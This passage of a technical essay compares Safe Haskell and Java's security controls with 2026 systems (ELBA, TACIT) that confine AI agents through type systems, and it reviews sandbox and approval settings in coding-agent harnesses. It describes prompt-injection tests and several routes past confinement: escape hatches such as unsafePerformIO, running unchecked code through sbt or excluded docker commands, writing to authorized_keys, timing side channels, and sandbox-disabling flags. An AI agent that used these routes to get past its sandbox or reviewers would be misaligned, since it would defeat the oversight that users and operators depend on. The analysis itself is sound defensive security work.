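Safe Haskell is still part of GHC. GHC's current documentation doesn't describe the feature as deprecated and recommends it for building restricted plugin systems. Removal came up again in a later discussion of language editions, a plan for grouping Haskell's extensions, and one participant objected that nobody had proposed a replacement.

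People also still maintain the labels. In May 2026, *Turn `Trustworthy` into `Safe` in `base` where possible* (Jeltsch, 2026) tightened labels in five files of GHC's base library. This reduces the trusted computing base, since the compiler now checks modules that users previously had to trust. A module's label can also depend on surrounding code. A draft change from the same day makes one module `Safe` when built with GHC 10.0 but `Trustworthy` when built with the previous version, where the module has to define an extra function using internal parts of the library.

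The renovation Eisenberg called for doesn't appear to have happened. Safe Haskell is therefore maintained but has no clear owner, and its remaining users have to judge for themselves how far to rely on it. They now include AI agent researchers, since ELBA relies on it to confine an agent's program.

### Java's Security Manager

Java's Security Manager decided at runtime whether a piece of code could perform a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or using the network. Safe Haskell leaves this job to libraries. Terei and colleagues describe the Security Manager's method, called stack inspection. Java labeled each class by where its code came from, so an applet from the web had fewer privileges than code on the user's disk. Before a sensitive operation, the Security Manager checked the chain of functions that had led to it.

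An applet could, for example, open a file through a trusted file library. The library checked the file name, enabled its privilege to use files, and called Java's method for opening one. That method called the Security Manager to check permission. The Security Manager searched back through the callers, reached the library first, found its privilege enabled, and allowed the operation. If the applet called the method directly, the Security Manager reached the applet's untrusted code first and raised an exception.

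Like `RIO`, this design made the trusted library responsible for checking its arguments. Terei and colleagues put the resulting slowdown at up to 9%. The design worked only if Java's standard library called the Security Manager before every sensitive operation. A new method without that call would have the same flaw as a `rioDeleteFile` that never calls `pathOK`.

In the 2021 discussion that Eisenberg started, Dukhovni called Java's sandbox too complex to be obviously correct and said that its long history of bugs had justified his doubts. Joachim Durchholz, who had experience with Java's sandboxes, thought that their developers had put more effort into adding features than into checking how new features affected old ones, and that the budget for security work was too small.

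OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager for removal in Java 17, released in September 2021, through a proposal called JEP 411. Web browsers had stopped running applets by then, and OpenJDK's developers said people had rarely used the Security Manager to protect servers. They also called its permissions brittle. It could not restrict one operation and leave the rest alone, so a developer who only wanted to limit which folder a program could read also had to list every other permission the program and its libraries needed.

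Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in March 2025 under JEP 486. Java now fails to start if someone tries to enable it from the command line, and a program that tries to install one gets an exception. Many of the old classes and methods remain for now so that existing libraries still compile and run. OpenJDK recommends confining untrusted code with tools outside Java, such as containers and virtual machines. Smith had likewise concluded that his students' Haskell programs should be confined with tools outside the language.

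The change removed a large amount of trusted code, since Java's maintainers no longer have to put a permission check in every sensitive library method. But Java now has no built-in way to let one library in a program read files while stopping another from doing so.

### Approval by whoever launches the program

OpenJDK's newer controls protect something narrower, integrity, which means that code can rely on Java's own rules. For example, a private field stays private, and an array has no elements beyond its end. Pressler and colleagues call the policy behind these controls *integrity by default*. It requires an application's developer to approve features such as native code.

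JEP 472 made Java 24 warn about unapproved native access. The person launching a program can approve a module's use of native code with an option such as `--enable-native-access=com.example.images`. The developer can also write an approval into the main file of a packaged application. A library can't approve itself, so a new dependency can't silently gain native access once OpenJDK turns the warnings into errors.

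OpenJDK is withdrawing the memory methods of `sun.misc.Unsafe` in stages. It first added replacements, one in Java 9 for fast access to fields and arrays and one in Java 22 for memory outside Java's control. In Java 23, JEP 471 deprecated the old methods for removal, so compiling code that used them produced a warning. JEP 498 added a run-time warning in Java 24. Under the published plan, the methods will later throw an exception by default, and OpenJDK will eventually delete them.

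OpenJDK chose this slow schedule because so much software depends on the class, often through other packages. The warnings also reach people who didn't know they depended on it. For example, a company whose reporting library uses an old version of a popular package may see the warning in its own logs and can then ask the library's author for an update.

Java 26, released in March 2026, applied the same approach to final fields, which a program is supposed to set only once. Under JEP 500, Java warns when code uses reflection to change one. OpenJDK plans to forbid such changes unless the application's developer allows them.

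### One flag for everything

A launch option can also approve far more code than necessary. Many Java applications load all their libraries from the *class path*, a list of files that Java doesn't divide into named modules. The option that approves native code there, `--enable-native-access=ALL-UNNAMED`, covers every library on the list. Suppose a developer adds it to get rid of a warning about one image library that contains C code. If an update to an unrelated library later brings in native code, Java loads that code without a warning too.

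The option for `sun.misc.Unsafe`, `--sun-misc-unsafe-memory-access=allow`, is just as broad and turns off the warnings for every library in the program. Java's launcher also reads options from an environment variable, so an administrator can apply them to many programs at once. Someone who later launches one of those programs may not know that anyone has approved them.

Even an approval limited to one named module doesn't confine that module, because its C code shares memory with the rest of the program. An auditor can still use the module's name to decide where to start reading.

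GHC also has a blanket flag, `-fno-safe-haskell`, which makes it ignore a module's declared label. mpickering (2018) reported the need for one in *Implement a flag which disables safe Haskell*, and version 8.8 introduced it. According to GHC's documentation, the flag is mainly useful for people who compile with plugins that modify the compiler's work. Using such a plugin marks a module as unsafe, which can make other modules fail their checks. If a build script contains the flag, GHC no longer enforces the labels in the source.

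### Who decides and who pays

The two languages now put similar decisions in different hands.

| Control | Who makes the decision | If nobody makes it |
|---|---|---|
| `Safe` in Haskell | The author asks and GHC checks | GHC infers a label |
| `Trustworthy` in Haskell | The author | GHC infers safe or unsafe |
| Package trust in Haskell | Whoever compiles the program | GHC trusts every package |
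| Native access in Java 24 | Whoever launches the program | Java allows it and prints a warning |
| Memory methods of `sun.misc.Unsafe` in Java 24 | Whoever launches the program | Java allows them and prints a warning |

A library's author knows the code best and can judge whether its interface is sound, but has little incentive to label the library accurately. Oleg complained that Safe Haskell needed cooperation from every maintainer even though hardly anyone used it. Unsurprisingly, some maintainers chose whichever label caused the fewest errors.

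The person who launches a program has more reason to care, since an attack would harm their own data, but they usually know much less about the code. A developer who sees a warning about an unfamiliar library can look into it, or can add the blanket option `ALL-UNNAMED` without investigating. OpenJDK's policy ensures that someone makes a decision, but not that they understand it. No one has published a count of how many Java applications use the blanket option, which would show how well the policy works in practice.

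Compiler developers have to maintain both features whether or not anyone uses them, which largely explains why the Security Manager disappeared and Safe Haskell nearly did. Lack of use also weakened Safe Haskell less visibly. Because few people used it to run hostile code, the missing ban on `DerivingVia` could go unfixed for more than two years, and few users demanded an urgent repair when Eisenberg pointed to a hole in the type system. Terei and colleagues had written that any bug that breaks the guarantees should count as a security bug, but that rule depends on having users who would notice if GHC's developers failed to follow it.

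Java's newer controls are more likely to survive because OpenJDK has reasons to keep them even if no one uses Java to run untrusted code. For example, the virtual machine can run programs faster if it can assume that final fields never change. But these controls don't address excess authority. In both languages, limits on access to files and accounts now have to come from the operating system or a carefully written library.

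## Agents confined by a type system: what the proofs assume and the tests show

ELBA and TACIT, the two 2026 research systems, apply the idea behind `RIO` to AI agents by running a model's program only if a compiler accepts it. ELBA uses Haskell, and its designers proved a theorem about what an agent's program can do. TACIT uses Scala, and its designers tested it on a wider range of tasks. In both systems, programs still reach files and accounts through hand-written libraries, and neither the theorem nor the tests show that those libraries are correct.

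### Haskell programs of a required type

ELBA is a Haskell library built around one function, `agent`. An application's developer gives `agent` a prompt, a list of definitions the model may use, and the type of result the application needs. According to Zhou and colleagues, ELBA then asks the model for a Haskell program of that type and checks the program's type. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. A program that passes runs in a Haskell interpreter.

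The required type can rule out all effects. In one example, the model behind a public web calculator must produce an `Int`, a whole number. A visitor might ask it to delete the server's files and then compute a factorial. The model may write a program that does both, but any code that accesses files has `IO` in its type, so ELBA rejects the program before it runs.

Most agents need some effects, and for these the developer defines a type that allows only certain operations. The paper's main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. Its library puts each DBLP record in a wrapper called `Trusted`, hides the constructor, and provides a function that writes only `Trusted` records to the bibliography. The agent can sort and filter the records, but it can't add one that it invented. In a test on 100 topics, ELBA produced no incorrect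 citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with a web search tool produced 19 among 1,002.

A program that an agent writes can call `agent`, for example to have a model read a search result and decide what to do next. Haskell infers the inner call's type from the surrounding code, so the second model is restricted at least as tightly as the first.

### Paths as capabilities

ELBA's file library also has a type named `RIO`, but programs name files differently than in GHC's guide. The plugin in the guide passes a file name as text, which `pathOK` must check. ELBA's `readRIO` and `writeRIO` accept only a `Path`, which is a capability for a particular folder or file. The library hides the constructor of `Path`, so a program can't make one from text, and `readRIO "/etc/passwd"` doesn't compile.

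The application supplies the first `Path`, for a root folder, and the operator `//` turns it into a narrower one:

```
backup root = do
  notes <- readRIO (root // "notes.txt")
  writeRIO (root // "old/notes.txt") notes
```

This design removes one weakness of the restricted-IO example. If someone adds a file-deletion function that takes a `Path`, no caller can pass it an unapproved location, so the function's author doesn't have to remember a separate check.

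The agent still chooses the text after `//`, and no type distinguishes `"notes.txt"` from `"../private.txt"`. The `//` operator therefore has to check the path while the program runs. It follows any symbolic links and rejects a result outside the original folder. Haskell's compiler can't verify that this handwritten check is correct.

The published type of `//` is `Path -> String -> Path`, without `IO`, although following a symbolic link requires reading the disk. If that type is exact, the library must either use an escape hatch such as `unsafePerformIO` inside `//` or postpone the check until the program uses the path. Zhou and colleagues don't explain which it does. The choice matters because checking too early would allow file races like those that Tan and Croft found in Java.

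### ELBA's soundness theorem

The theorem concerns any typed language L, such as Haskell, and compares it with the same language after someone adds `agent` to it. Let ⊢ₗ *e* : *t* mean that *e* is a program of type *t* in L. Let traces(*e*) be the set of all sequences of tool calls with visible effects that *e* can make. A *type system property* for *t* is a statement *P* about such sets that is true of every program of that type:

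for every *e* in L, if ⊢ₗ *e* : *t*, then *P*(traces(*e*))

For example, *t* could be `RIO ()` and *P* could be "no call touches a file outside the root folder".

Zhou and colleagues then define L-agent, which is L plus the function `agent`. Each call to `agent` has a limit *n* on how many levels of further agents it may start. They prove that every type system property for L is also a type system property for L-agent.

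The proof works by showing that `agent` gives programs no new powers. Zhou and colleagues take a program *e* of type *t* that contains `agent` calls and rewrite it as an ordinary L program, *e′*, by replacing every call with an ordinary function that does the same job. When the limit is 0, this function returns `Nothing`, which stands for a missing result. When the limit is *n* + 1, it requests a program from the model and checks the program's type, returning `Nothing` if the check fails. If the check succeeds, any `agent` calls inside the new program have a limit of at most *n*, so the function replaces them in the same way and runs the result.

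By induction on *n*, the rewritten program makes the same tool calls as the original, so traces(*e′*) = traces(*e*). Since *e′* is an ordinary program of type *t*, *P* is true of traces(*e′*), and therefore of traces(*e*).

The proof treats the language model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs, so the theorem holds for any model, including a hostile one or one that obeys instructions planted by an attacker. Tests of particular models could not establish this.

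### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem extends a guarantee to agents only if the guarantee already holds for ordinary programs. Suppose `//` compared only the start of a path, like the faulty `pathOK` described earlier. The expression `readRIO (root // "../private.txt")` would have a permitted type but would read a file outside the root folder. Since a person could also write this expression, the statement about the root folder would be false for ordinary Haskell programs. It would therefore not be a type system property, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. An agent could read the private file even though the proof was correct.

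The same reasoning applies to every function on the developer's list of definitions, and to the type checker and interpreter. An error in any of them makes the guarantee unreliable.

Zhou and colleagues avoided writing new trusted code for information flow by using LIO, an existing Haskell library whose developers had published soundness proofs. Zhou and colleagues offer no such proof for the file library.

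Escape hatches can also make the premise fail. In unrestricted Haskell, a program of type `Int` can delete files through `unsafePerformIO`, so even the calculator's guarantee would be false. In a footnote, Zhou and colleagues write that the loophole has "long been plugged" by Safe Haskell, and that they can restrict an agent's code to the safe subset with a compiler flag. They don't say whether ELBA sets the flag or whether it was on during their tests. ELBA's code is public, so readers can look for the flag there.

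"Long been plugged" is also too strong, because the feature allowed `DerivingVia` for more than two years and had an open issue about `unsafeCoerce` in 2021.

ELBA may have a second barrier. It instructs the model to write a single Haskell expression, which can't contain an import, and to use only what is in Haskell's Prelude or on the developer's own list. The Prelude doesn't include `unsafePerformIO`. If the interpreter also rejects every other name, an agent has no direct way to call that function, with or without the flag. But the prompt alone can't enforce this restriction, and developers can turn on language extensions such as Template Haskell, which would give the agent's code another way to escape.

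### Scala programs in safe mode

TACIT is an MCP server that existing agents, such as Claude Code, can connect to. The agent sends it Scala snippets, and TACIT compiles each one, runs it if compilation succeeds, and returns the output. Odersky and colleagues built the system on *capture checking*, an experimental Scala 3 feature that records in a value's type which capabilities the value can use. For example, a function that writes text to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. A function that holds no capabilities has a plain arrow in its type, as in `String -> String`.

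TACIT uses this distinction to protect secrets. It returns the contents of protected files inside a wrapper called `Classified`. An agent's program can change the contents with the `map` method, which accepts only functions with a plain arrow. The program can therefore convert a password to capital letters, but the compiler rejects the program if it tries to print the password or save it in another file. Printing the wrapper shows the agent only asterisks, while the user can see the contents through a separate channel. To summarize a secret document, the program can pass it to a second model that the user trusts, and the summary comes back inside the same kind of wrapper.

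A capability also lasts only as long as the block of code that receives it. A program gets access to files by calling `requestFileSystem` with a folder name and a block of code. The compiler rejects any attempt to take the access out of the block, for instance by returning a function that would read a file later.

Ordinary Scala has features that let a program hide a capability from the compiler, so TACIT requires an agent's code to follow the six rules of *safe mode*.

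| Rule in safe mode | What a program might do without it |
|---|---|
| No unchecked type casts or pattern matches | Give a value a type that no longer lists its capabilities |
| Nothing from the module `caps.unsafe` | Use Scala's own escape hatches from capture checking |
| No `@unchecked` annotations | Switch off a check at one place in the code |
| No runtime reflection | Find and call methods that the compiler didn't see it use |
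| Capture checking and explicit nulls on, with changes to data tracked | Compile without any record of its capabilities |
| Only global objects and functions that are themselves safe | Call a library function whose effects don't show in its type |

Safe mode allows exceptions because forbidding them would be impractical when even a division by zero raises one. An exception's message can carry secret data, so TACIT catches exceptions at runtime and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any others.

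### The code that TACIT trusts

According to Odersky and colleagues, TACIT's guarantee depends on the Scala compiler with capture checking and safe mode, TACIT's library, the runtime that executes the code, and the second model if the user sets one up. They don't trust the model that writes the code, and they assume it may cooperate fully with an attacker.

The reusable library, including the `Classified` wrapper and the connection to the second model, is about 1,000 lines of Scala. One person could read all of it carefully, but it is a small part of the trusted computing base. Each new kind of task also needs a layer of typed functions, which took a few hundred lines for each customer service domain in the team's tests. According to lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's page on GitHub, the build automatically fetches the latest nightly Scala compiler, so the compiler that enforces the rules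 can change from one day to the next. The second model, according to the same page, can be any service with an OpenAI-compatible interface, so whoever configures TACIT decides where the secrets go.

Library authors who need features that safe mode forbids can mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the restrictions and leaves its author responsible for showing that it is safe. This trust label is much like Haskell's `Trustworthy`. `@rejectSafe` hides selected parts of such a module from agents' code.

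The paper illustrates `@assumeSafe` with memoization, which means saving a function's results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. In slightly adapted form, the class is:

```
@assumeSafe
class Memo[In, Out](compute: In -> Out):
  @untrackedCaptures
  private val saved = HashMap[In, Out]()
  def apply(input: In): Out =
    saved.getOrElseUpdate(input, compute(input))
```

The first call with a given input runs `compute` and saves the answer, and later calls with that input return the saved answer. Saving is an effect, but `@untrackedCaptures` stops the compiler from tracking it, so the compiler treats a `Memo` as a pure function. To justify this, the author has to verify that `saved` holds only the results of earlier calls and that `compute` always gives the same answer for the same input.

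A small change could make the label wrong. Suppose someone adds a method called `keys` that lists the saved inputs. A program could then use the cache on a password inside `Classified.map`, which the compiler would allow because the cache looks pure. Outside the wrapper, the program could call `keys` and get the password as ordinary text. Like `make_room` in the Rust example, `keys` would contain no suspicious operation. Marking it `@rejectSafe` would prevent the leak, but only if the author noticed the problem.

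Safe mode has also relied on manual lists. The GitHub page describes a validator that searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns of text, with a move to the compiler's own safe mode still planned. The page also reports the results of the paper's main security test, so that test probably ran with the validator, although capture checking was on too. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of later instructions in a directory of MCP servers, describes both the validator and the compiler's safe mode, which is on by default.

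A list of forbidden patterns has the same weakness as Safe Haskell's list of forbidden extensions, because someone has to keep it up to date. In the GitHub page's example, a developer who adds database access to TACIT's library also has to add patterns for Java's own database classes to the validator. Otherwise, an agent's code could use those classes directly and bypass the new capability.

### What it takes to prove a library sound

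Odersky and colleagues write that it is possible in principle to prove that the boundary between safe and exempt code is sound, as others have done for Rust. Earlier work includes machine-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, but safe mode has no such proof yet.

*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first machine-checked safety proof for a realistic subset of Rust. It defines, in formal logic, what it means for a program to own or share a value of each type. It then proves that Rust's typing rules are consistent with these definitions, and that a program consistent with them never has undefined behavior. These two proofs cover all programs and had to be done only once.

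Each library that contains unsafe code still needs its own proof that every public function behaves as the meaning of its type requires. Once all these libraries have been proved, any program that uses them is safe if it contains no unsafe code of its own. ELBA's theorem does not include this step because it assumes that the libraries behave as they should.

Jung and colleagues did this for `Cell`, a small type in Rust's standard library. A `Cell` holds one value, and a program can replace that value even while several references to the cell exist, which Rust normally forbids. They first had to state exactly when this is safe. All the references must stay in one thread, and only one operation can access the contents at a time. They expressed this rule as a token that belongs to a thread. A function gives up the token to open the cell and gets it back only after closing the cell. They then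 proved that the functions for reading and replacing the value follow the rule. The proof for `Mutex`, a lock that several threads share, also had to cover a program that takes the lock and never releases it.

The RustBelt project verified several other libraries, but only after translating them into a simplified language. That language leaves out how Rust cleans up after a program panics, and it treats access to memory shared between threads more simply than real Rust does. For `Mutex`, the project used its own basic lock instead of the operating system's. The work still uncovered a previously unknown soundness bug in Rust, which an earlier announcement of the project, *RustBelt* (2017), links to `MutexGuard`, the value that represents a held lock.

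Evans and colleagues thought this method was unlikely to scale to all Rust code but might be feasible for the standard library and other common packages. A library of 1,000 lines seems small enough for it. But RustBelt's proofs are about memory and threads. A proof that `//` never leaves its folder would also need a formal description of the file system, including symbolic links and other programs that can change them. Someone would have to define the policy as well, because no language's rules specify which files an agent should be able to read.

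### Attacks on the agents

For TACIT's main security test, Odersky and colleagues set up a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of ten planted attacks, such as fake system instructions and ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets. In another 11 tasks, the user asked for secrets directly or under a false pretext, such as by posing as an administrator who urgently had to replace credentials. The team ran all 131 trials on each model, both with and without the `Classified` wrapper.

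With the wrapper, neither model revealed a secret in any trial. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Most of these leaks came from the malicious users' requests. Sonnet resisted all 120 planted attacks even without the wrapper, so those trials couldn't show whether the wrapper made a difference for that model.

The team also tested TACIT with two other models on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants instructions in the data agents read. Across 1,926 attack trials in banking, office work, Slack and travel, the benchmark counted one attack as successful. In that trial, the user asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and the attacker planted a recommendation for a different one in the hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word, and the benchmark's scoring checked only whether the other hotel's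 name appeared. TACIT's policy allowed the agent to show reviews to the user.

Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem with newer models. All four they tested on AgentDojo's Slack tasks resisted every attack, even when ELBA enforced no policy, so the researchers forced the attacks to work. Agents in ELBA read data by passing it to an inner model along with instructions for the task. The researchers changed ELBA so that whenever the data contained the attack's marker, the inner model received only the data, including the attacker's instructions. They ran each of the 105 combinations of task and attack seven times, for 735 runs per model.

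The policy in these tests used LIO. When a model reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the data's source. After reading a stranger's web page, for example, it can do only what the policy allows that stranger to do.

| Model | Attacks resisted with policy | Attacks resisted without policy | Tasks completed with policy | Tasks completed without policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
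| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The perfect scores depend partly on human judgment. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with the policy as successful attacks because the agent had opened a certain web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 by hand and found that none broke the policy, which allows an agent to open a fixed address as long as it can't send private data that way.

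Forced attacks, which give the model only the attacker's instructions to follow, are stronger evidence for a type system than ordinary attacks. They show that the type system's limits held, whereas an attack that the model ignores doesn't test those limits.

### The cost in completed tasks

ELBA's policy reduced the share of tasks that agents completed under forced attack by 23 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. When nobody attacked, the models completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with the policy, compared with 14 to 18 without it. The policy can block ordinary requests because many of them require an agent to read something untrusted and then act on it.

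TACIT's results look much better, but most of them don't measure how a strict policy affects performance. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, the three models tested scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote typed Scala than when they used ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without. Compiler errors were a minor problem, and at most 8% of the code snippets on τ²-bench needed another attempt. But the airline and shop functions return ordinary data with no `Classified` wrapper. The comparison therefore shows that agents lose little performance by writing in a typed language, but not how much they would lose under a strict policy.

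The secrets test comes closer to measuring that. With the wrapper, Sonnet completed 99.2% of its ordinary tasks, up from 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0%, also an increase. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's lower score is partly an artifact, because the model sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack or ran out of time.

Both papers also compare their systems with CaMeL, in which a model writes its whole program before seeing any untrusted data and a special interpreter tracks where each value came from. With policies on and no attack, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of the Slack tasks, about half as many as ELBA, but ELBA took about three times as long. The TACIT paper describes its results as comparable to CaMeL's published ones, which overstates TACIT's performance with one of the two models, o4-mini-high. TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks with that model,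 while CaMeL completed 81%. With the other model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1%.

These comparisons depend heavily on the setup. CaMeL scores between 19% and 29% on the Slack tasks with policies on in ELBA's paper, and 49% or 69% in TACIT's paper, which used different models.

### Errors in the libraries

In these tests, the researchers checked whether a model could get past a library they took to be correct, and didn't look for errors in the libraries themselves. ELBA's tests covered the Slack and bibliography libraries, so its file library, with `//`, played no part in the reported results. TACIT's trials used its file library, and the researchers ran attacks with ready-made code to check that it refuses a direct request for a secret file. The paper doesn't mention attacks with symbolic links or unusual path names. TACIT's developers have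 automated tests for the library, but the paper reports no results from them.

According to the later instructions that Glama reproduces, TACIT's file library has to handle symbolic links whose targets don't exist yet. Writing through such a link would create the target, possibly outside the permitted folder, so the library has to check where the new file would go. It also has to leave links that lead elsewhere out of folder listings. Those links are common in Python and JavaScript projects.

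The types also don't determine how much access is appropriate. An agent's program chooses the folder it passes to `requestFileSystem`, and the compiler ensures only that the access ends with the block. The settings on the GitHub page include no limit on which folder a program may request. The later version adds a limit, which by default confines programs to the folder where the server started.

An agent's program can also wrap any text in `Classified` and save it to a protected file. The later instructions warn that an agent could overwrite `.ssh/authorized_keys`, which on many computers lists the keys that can log in to an account. An attacker who got an agent to add a key could log in, even though no secret had leaked and every type was correct. A setting prevents such writes, but it is off by default. The wrapper was designed to keep secrets from getting out, and the 131 trials checked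 the agent's output for secrets, so they would not have detected this attack.

TACIT also confines only the code that passes through it. An agent such as Claude Code has its own tools for running commands and editing files, and it can use them to bypass the type system unless the user turns them off, as lampepfl recommends.

### External commands and side channels

Odersky and colleagues acknowledge two kinds of harm that TACIT doesn't prevent. One comes from external commands, which a program can use to run other software. Safe mode doesn't check that software, so the only protection is a list of permitted commands. They advise keeping the list short and adding an operating-system sandbox where security is critical.

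Even a short list of permitted commands can let an agent run code that safe mode never checked. The examples of safe commands include `sbt`, a tool for building Scala projects, whose build files can contain Scala code. An agent that can edit those files can add its own code and run it through `sbt`. The sample configuration in the later instructions also permits `scala`, `java` and `make`, which create the same problem.

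The other kind of harm comes from side channels, which reveal information through something other than a program's output, such as its running time. A function passed to `Classified.map` can't print a password, but it could finish quickly if the first letter comes early in the alphabet and slowly if it comes late. An agent that timed the function would learn one bit of the secret, and it could repeat this to learn more.

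## Reports from agent harnesses in use

Unlike the agents in ELBA and TACIT, widely used coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex act mostly by running shell commands. Permission rules determine whether the agent's harness runs a command, refuses it or asks the user first, and an operating-system sandbox limits which files and network addresses the running command can reach. Both controls have escape hatches, and the vendors have published some figures on how often people use these escape hatches. Several research groups have also looked for defects in the servers that supply agents with tools, but their results differ widely.

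### Settings that open the sandbox

Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on a user's own machine can write only to the project folder and temporary folders and have no network access, and Codex prompts the user before exceeding these limits. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes settings much like Claude Code's for the data company's coding agent, Cortex Code.

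| Harness | Setting | What it allows | Default | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Unsandboxed retry | The model can ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox | On | The user or an administrator |
| Claude Code | Fallback | Commands run without the sandbox if it can't start | On | The user or an administrator |
| Claude Code | `excludedCommands` | Listed commands run outside the sandbox | Empty list | Whoever wrote the list; an administrator can block a repository's list |
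| Claude Code | `bypassPermissions` mode | Commands run without approval | Off | The user |
| Codex | `danger-full-access` | Commands run without a sandbox | Off | The user |
| Codex | Approval policy `never` | Codex never stops to ask, but any sandbox stays on | Off | The user |
| Codex | Command rules | Commands that start with listed words run outside the sandbox | Empty list | The user |
| Cortex Code | `allowUnsandboxedCommands` | The agent can ask to run a command outside the sandbox | On | Whoever edits the settings |

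Codex also has a single flag that turns off both the sandbox and approvals. Its full name begins with "dangerously", but it has a shorter alias, `--yolo`.

Some of these settings interact. When Claude Code's model asks to retry a command outside the sandbox, the user normally sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed". But if the user has already written a rule allowing the command, that rule also approves the retry, and the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. A user who wrote the rule only to avoid repeated prompts may not have intended this. Java's `ALL-UNNAMED` option has a similar problem.

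A stranger can open an escape hatch through a repository's Claude Code settings, which can include a list of commands excluded from the sandbox. These settings apply even if the user has turned off the unsandboxed retry in their personal settings. An administrator can prevent this by turning off the retry for the whole organization, which makes Claude Code ignore any repository settings that loosen the sandbox. Excluded commands still need whatever approval the user's permission rules require.

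Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and tool servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. An agent's tool library is therefore not sandboxed unless the user runs all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

### Tools that fail inside a sandbox

Vendors keep these escape hatches partly because some common tools don't work without them. Anthropic's documentation lists many examples for Claude Code. Docker is incompatible with its sandbox. On a Mac, GitHub's and Google Cloud's command-line tools may fail to verify secure connections, and Git can't reach a server over SSH. Most database drivers fail on every system because they connect directly, while the sandbox sends all traffic through a filter.

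If a tool needs only one more folder or website, Anthropic recommends adding that to the sandbox's permissions. A tool that can't run in the sandbox has to go on the list of excluded commands, which run with all the user's access. If `docker compose` is excluded, for example, the agent can edit the file that tells Docker what to run and then run it outside the sandbox. TACIT's list of permitted commands has the same weakness.

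### Approval fatigue

The other reason is approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Odersky and colleagues cite it as a problem with existing agents, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents fewer requests as a benefit of the sandbox.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. This shows that users read the plans, but they may have rejected them because they wanted something different, so it doesn't show that they missed dangers in commands.

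Better evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

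The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own computers, so the 13.6% probably understates how often people catch dangerous commands in real work. The drop over time is more convincing because it compares people in the same setting. But part of the drop could come from people who click through prompts quickly, since they would reach 50 prompts sooner than careful readers.

Many users avoid the prompts by approving commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because the model can write any program and run it through the interpreter. If those percentages are shares of all active users, almost everyone with a rule had effectively allowed every command.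 If they are shares of users with rules, about 24% of active users had done so. Anthropic also reports growth of roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. Some of these may have run inside a container or virtual machine, where skipping approvals is much less risky, but Anthropic doesn't give separate figures. It also reports that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who turned off every prompt with people who turned off prompts for one harmless command.

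OpenAI has seen the same behavior among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`, but gives no percentage. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

All these figures come from companies' posts about their own products, which promote an alternative to manual approval. Outsiders could partly check the figures by counting the settings files that developers publish with their code, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

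### Models that approve commands

Codex and Claude Code can both use a second model to review requests instead of the user. In Codex this is called Auto-review, and users have to turn it on. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans in August 2026.

Auto-review greatly reduces how often Codex interrupts a person. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 would have required a person's approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer approach after four of the refusals, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

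A model that reviews an agent's commands becomes part of the trusted computing base, since a harmful command can run if the reviewer makes a mistake. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions, and it let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't clearly permit Claude to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

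The reviewer did better in the later experiment with paid testers, where it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. That may be more because the commands were obviously dangerous than because the reviewer had improved. The 52 real actions are probably a better guide to everyday use, although the sample is small and leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

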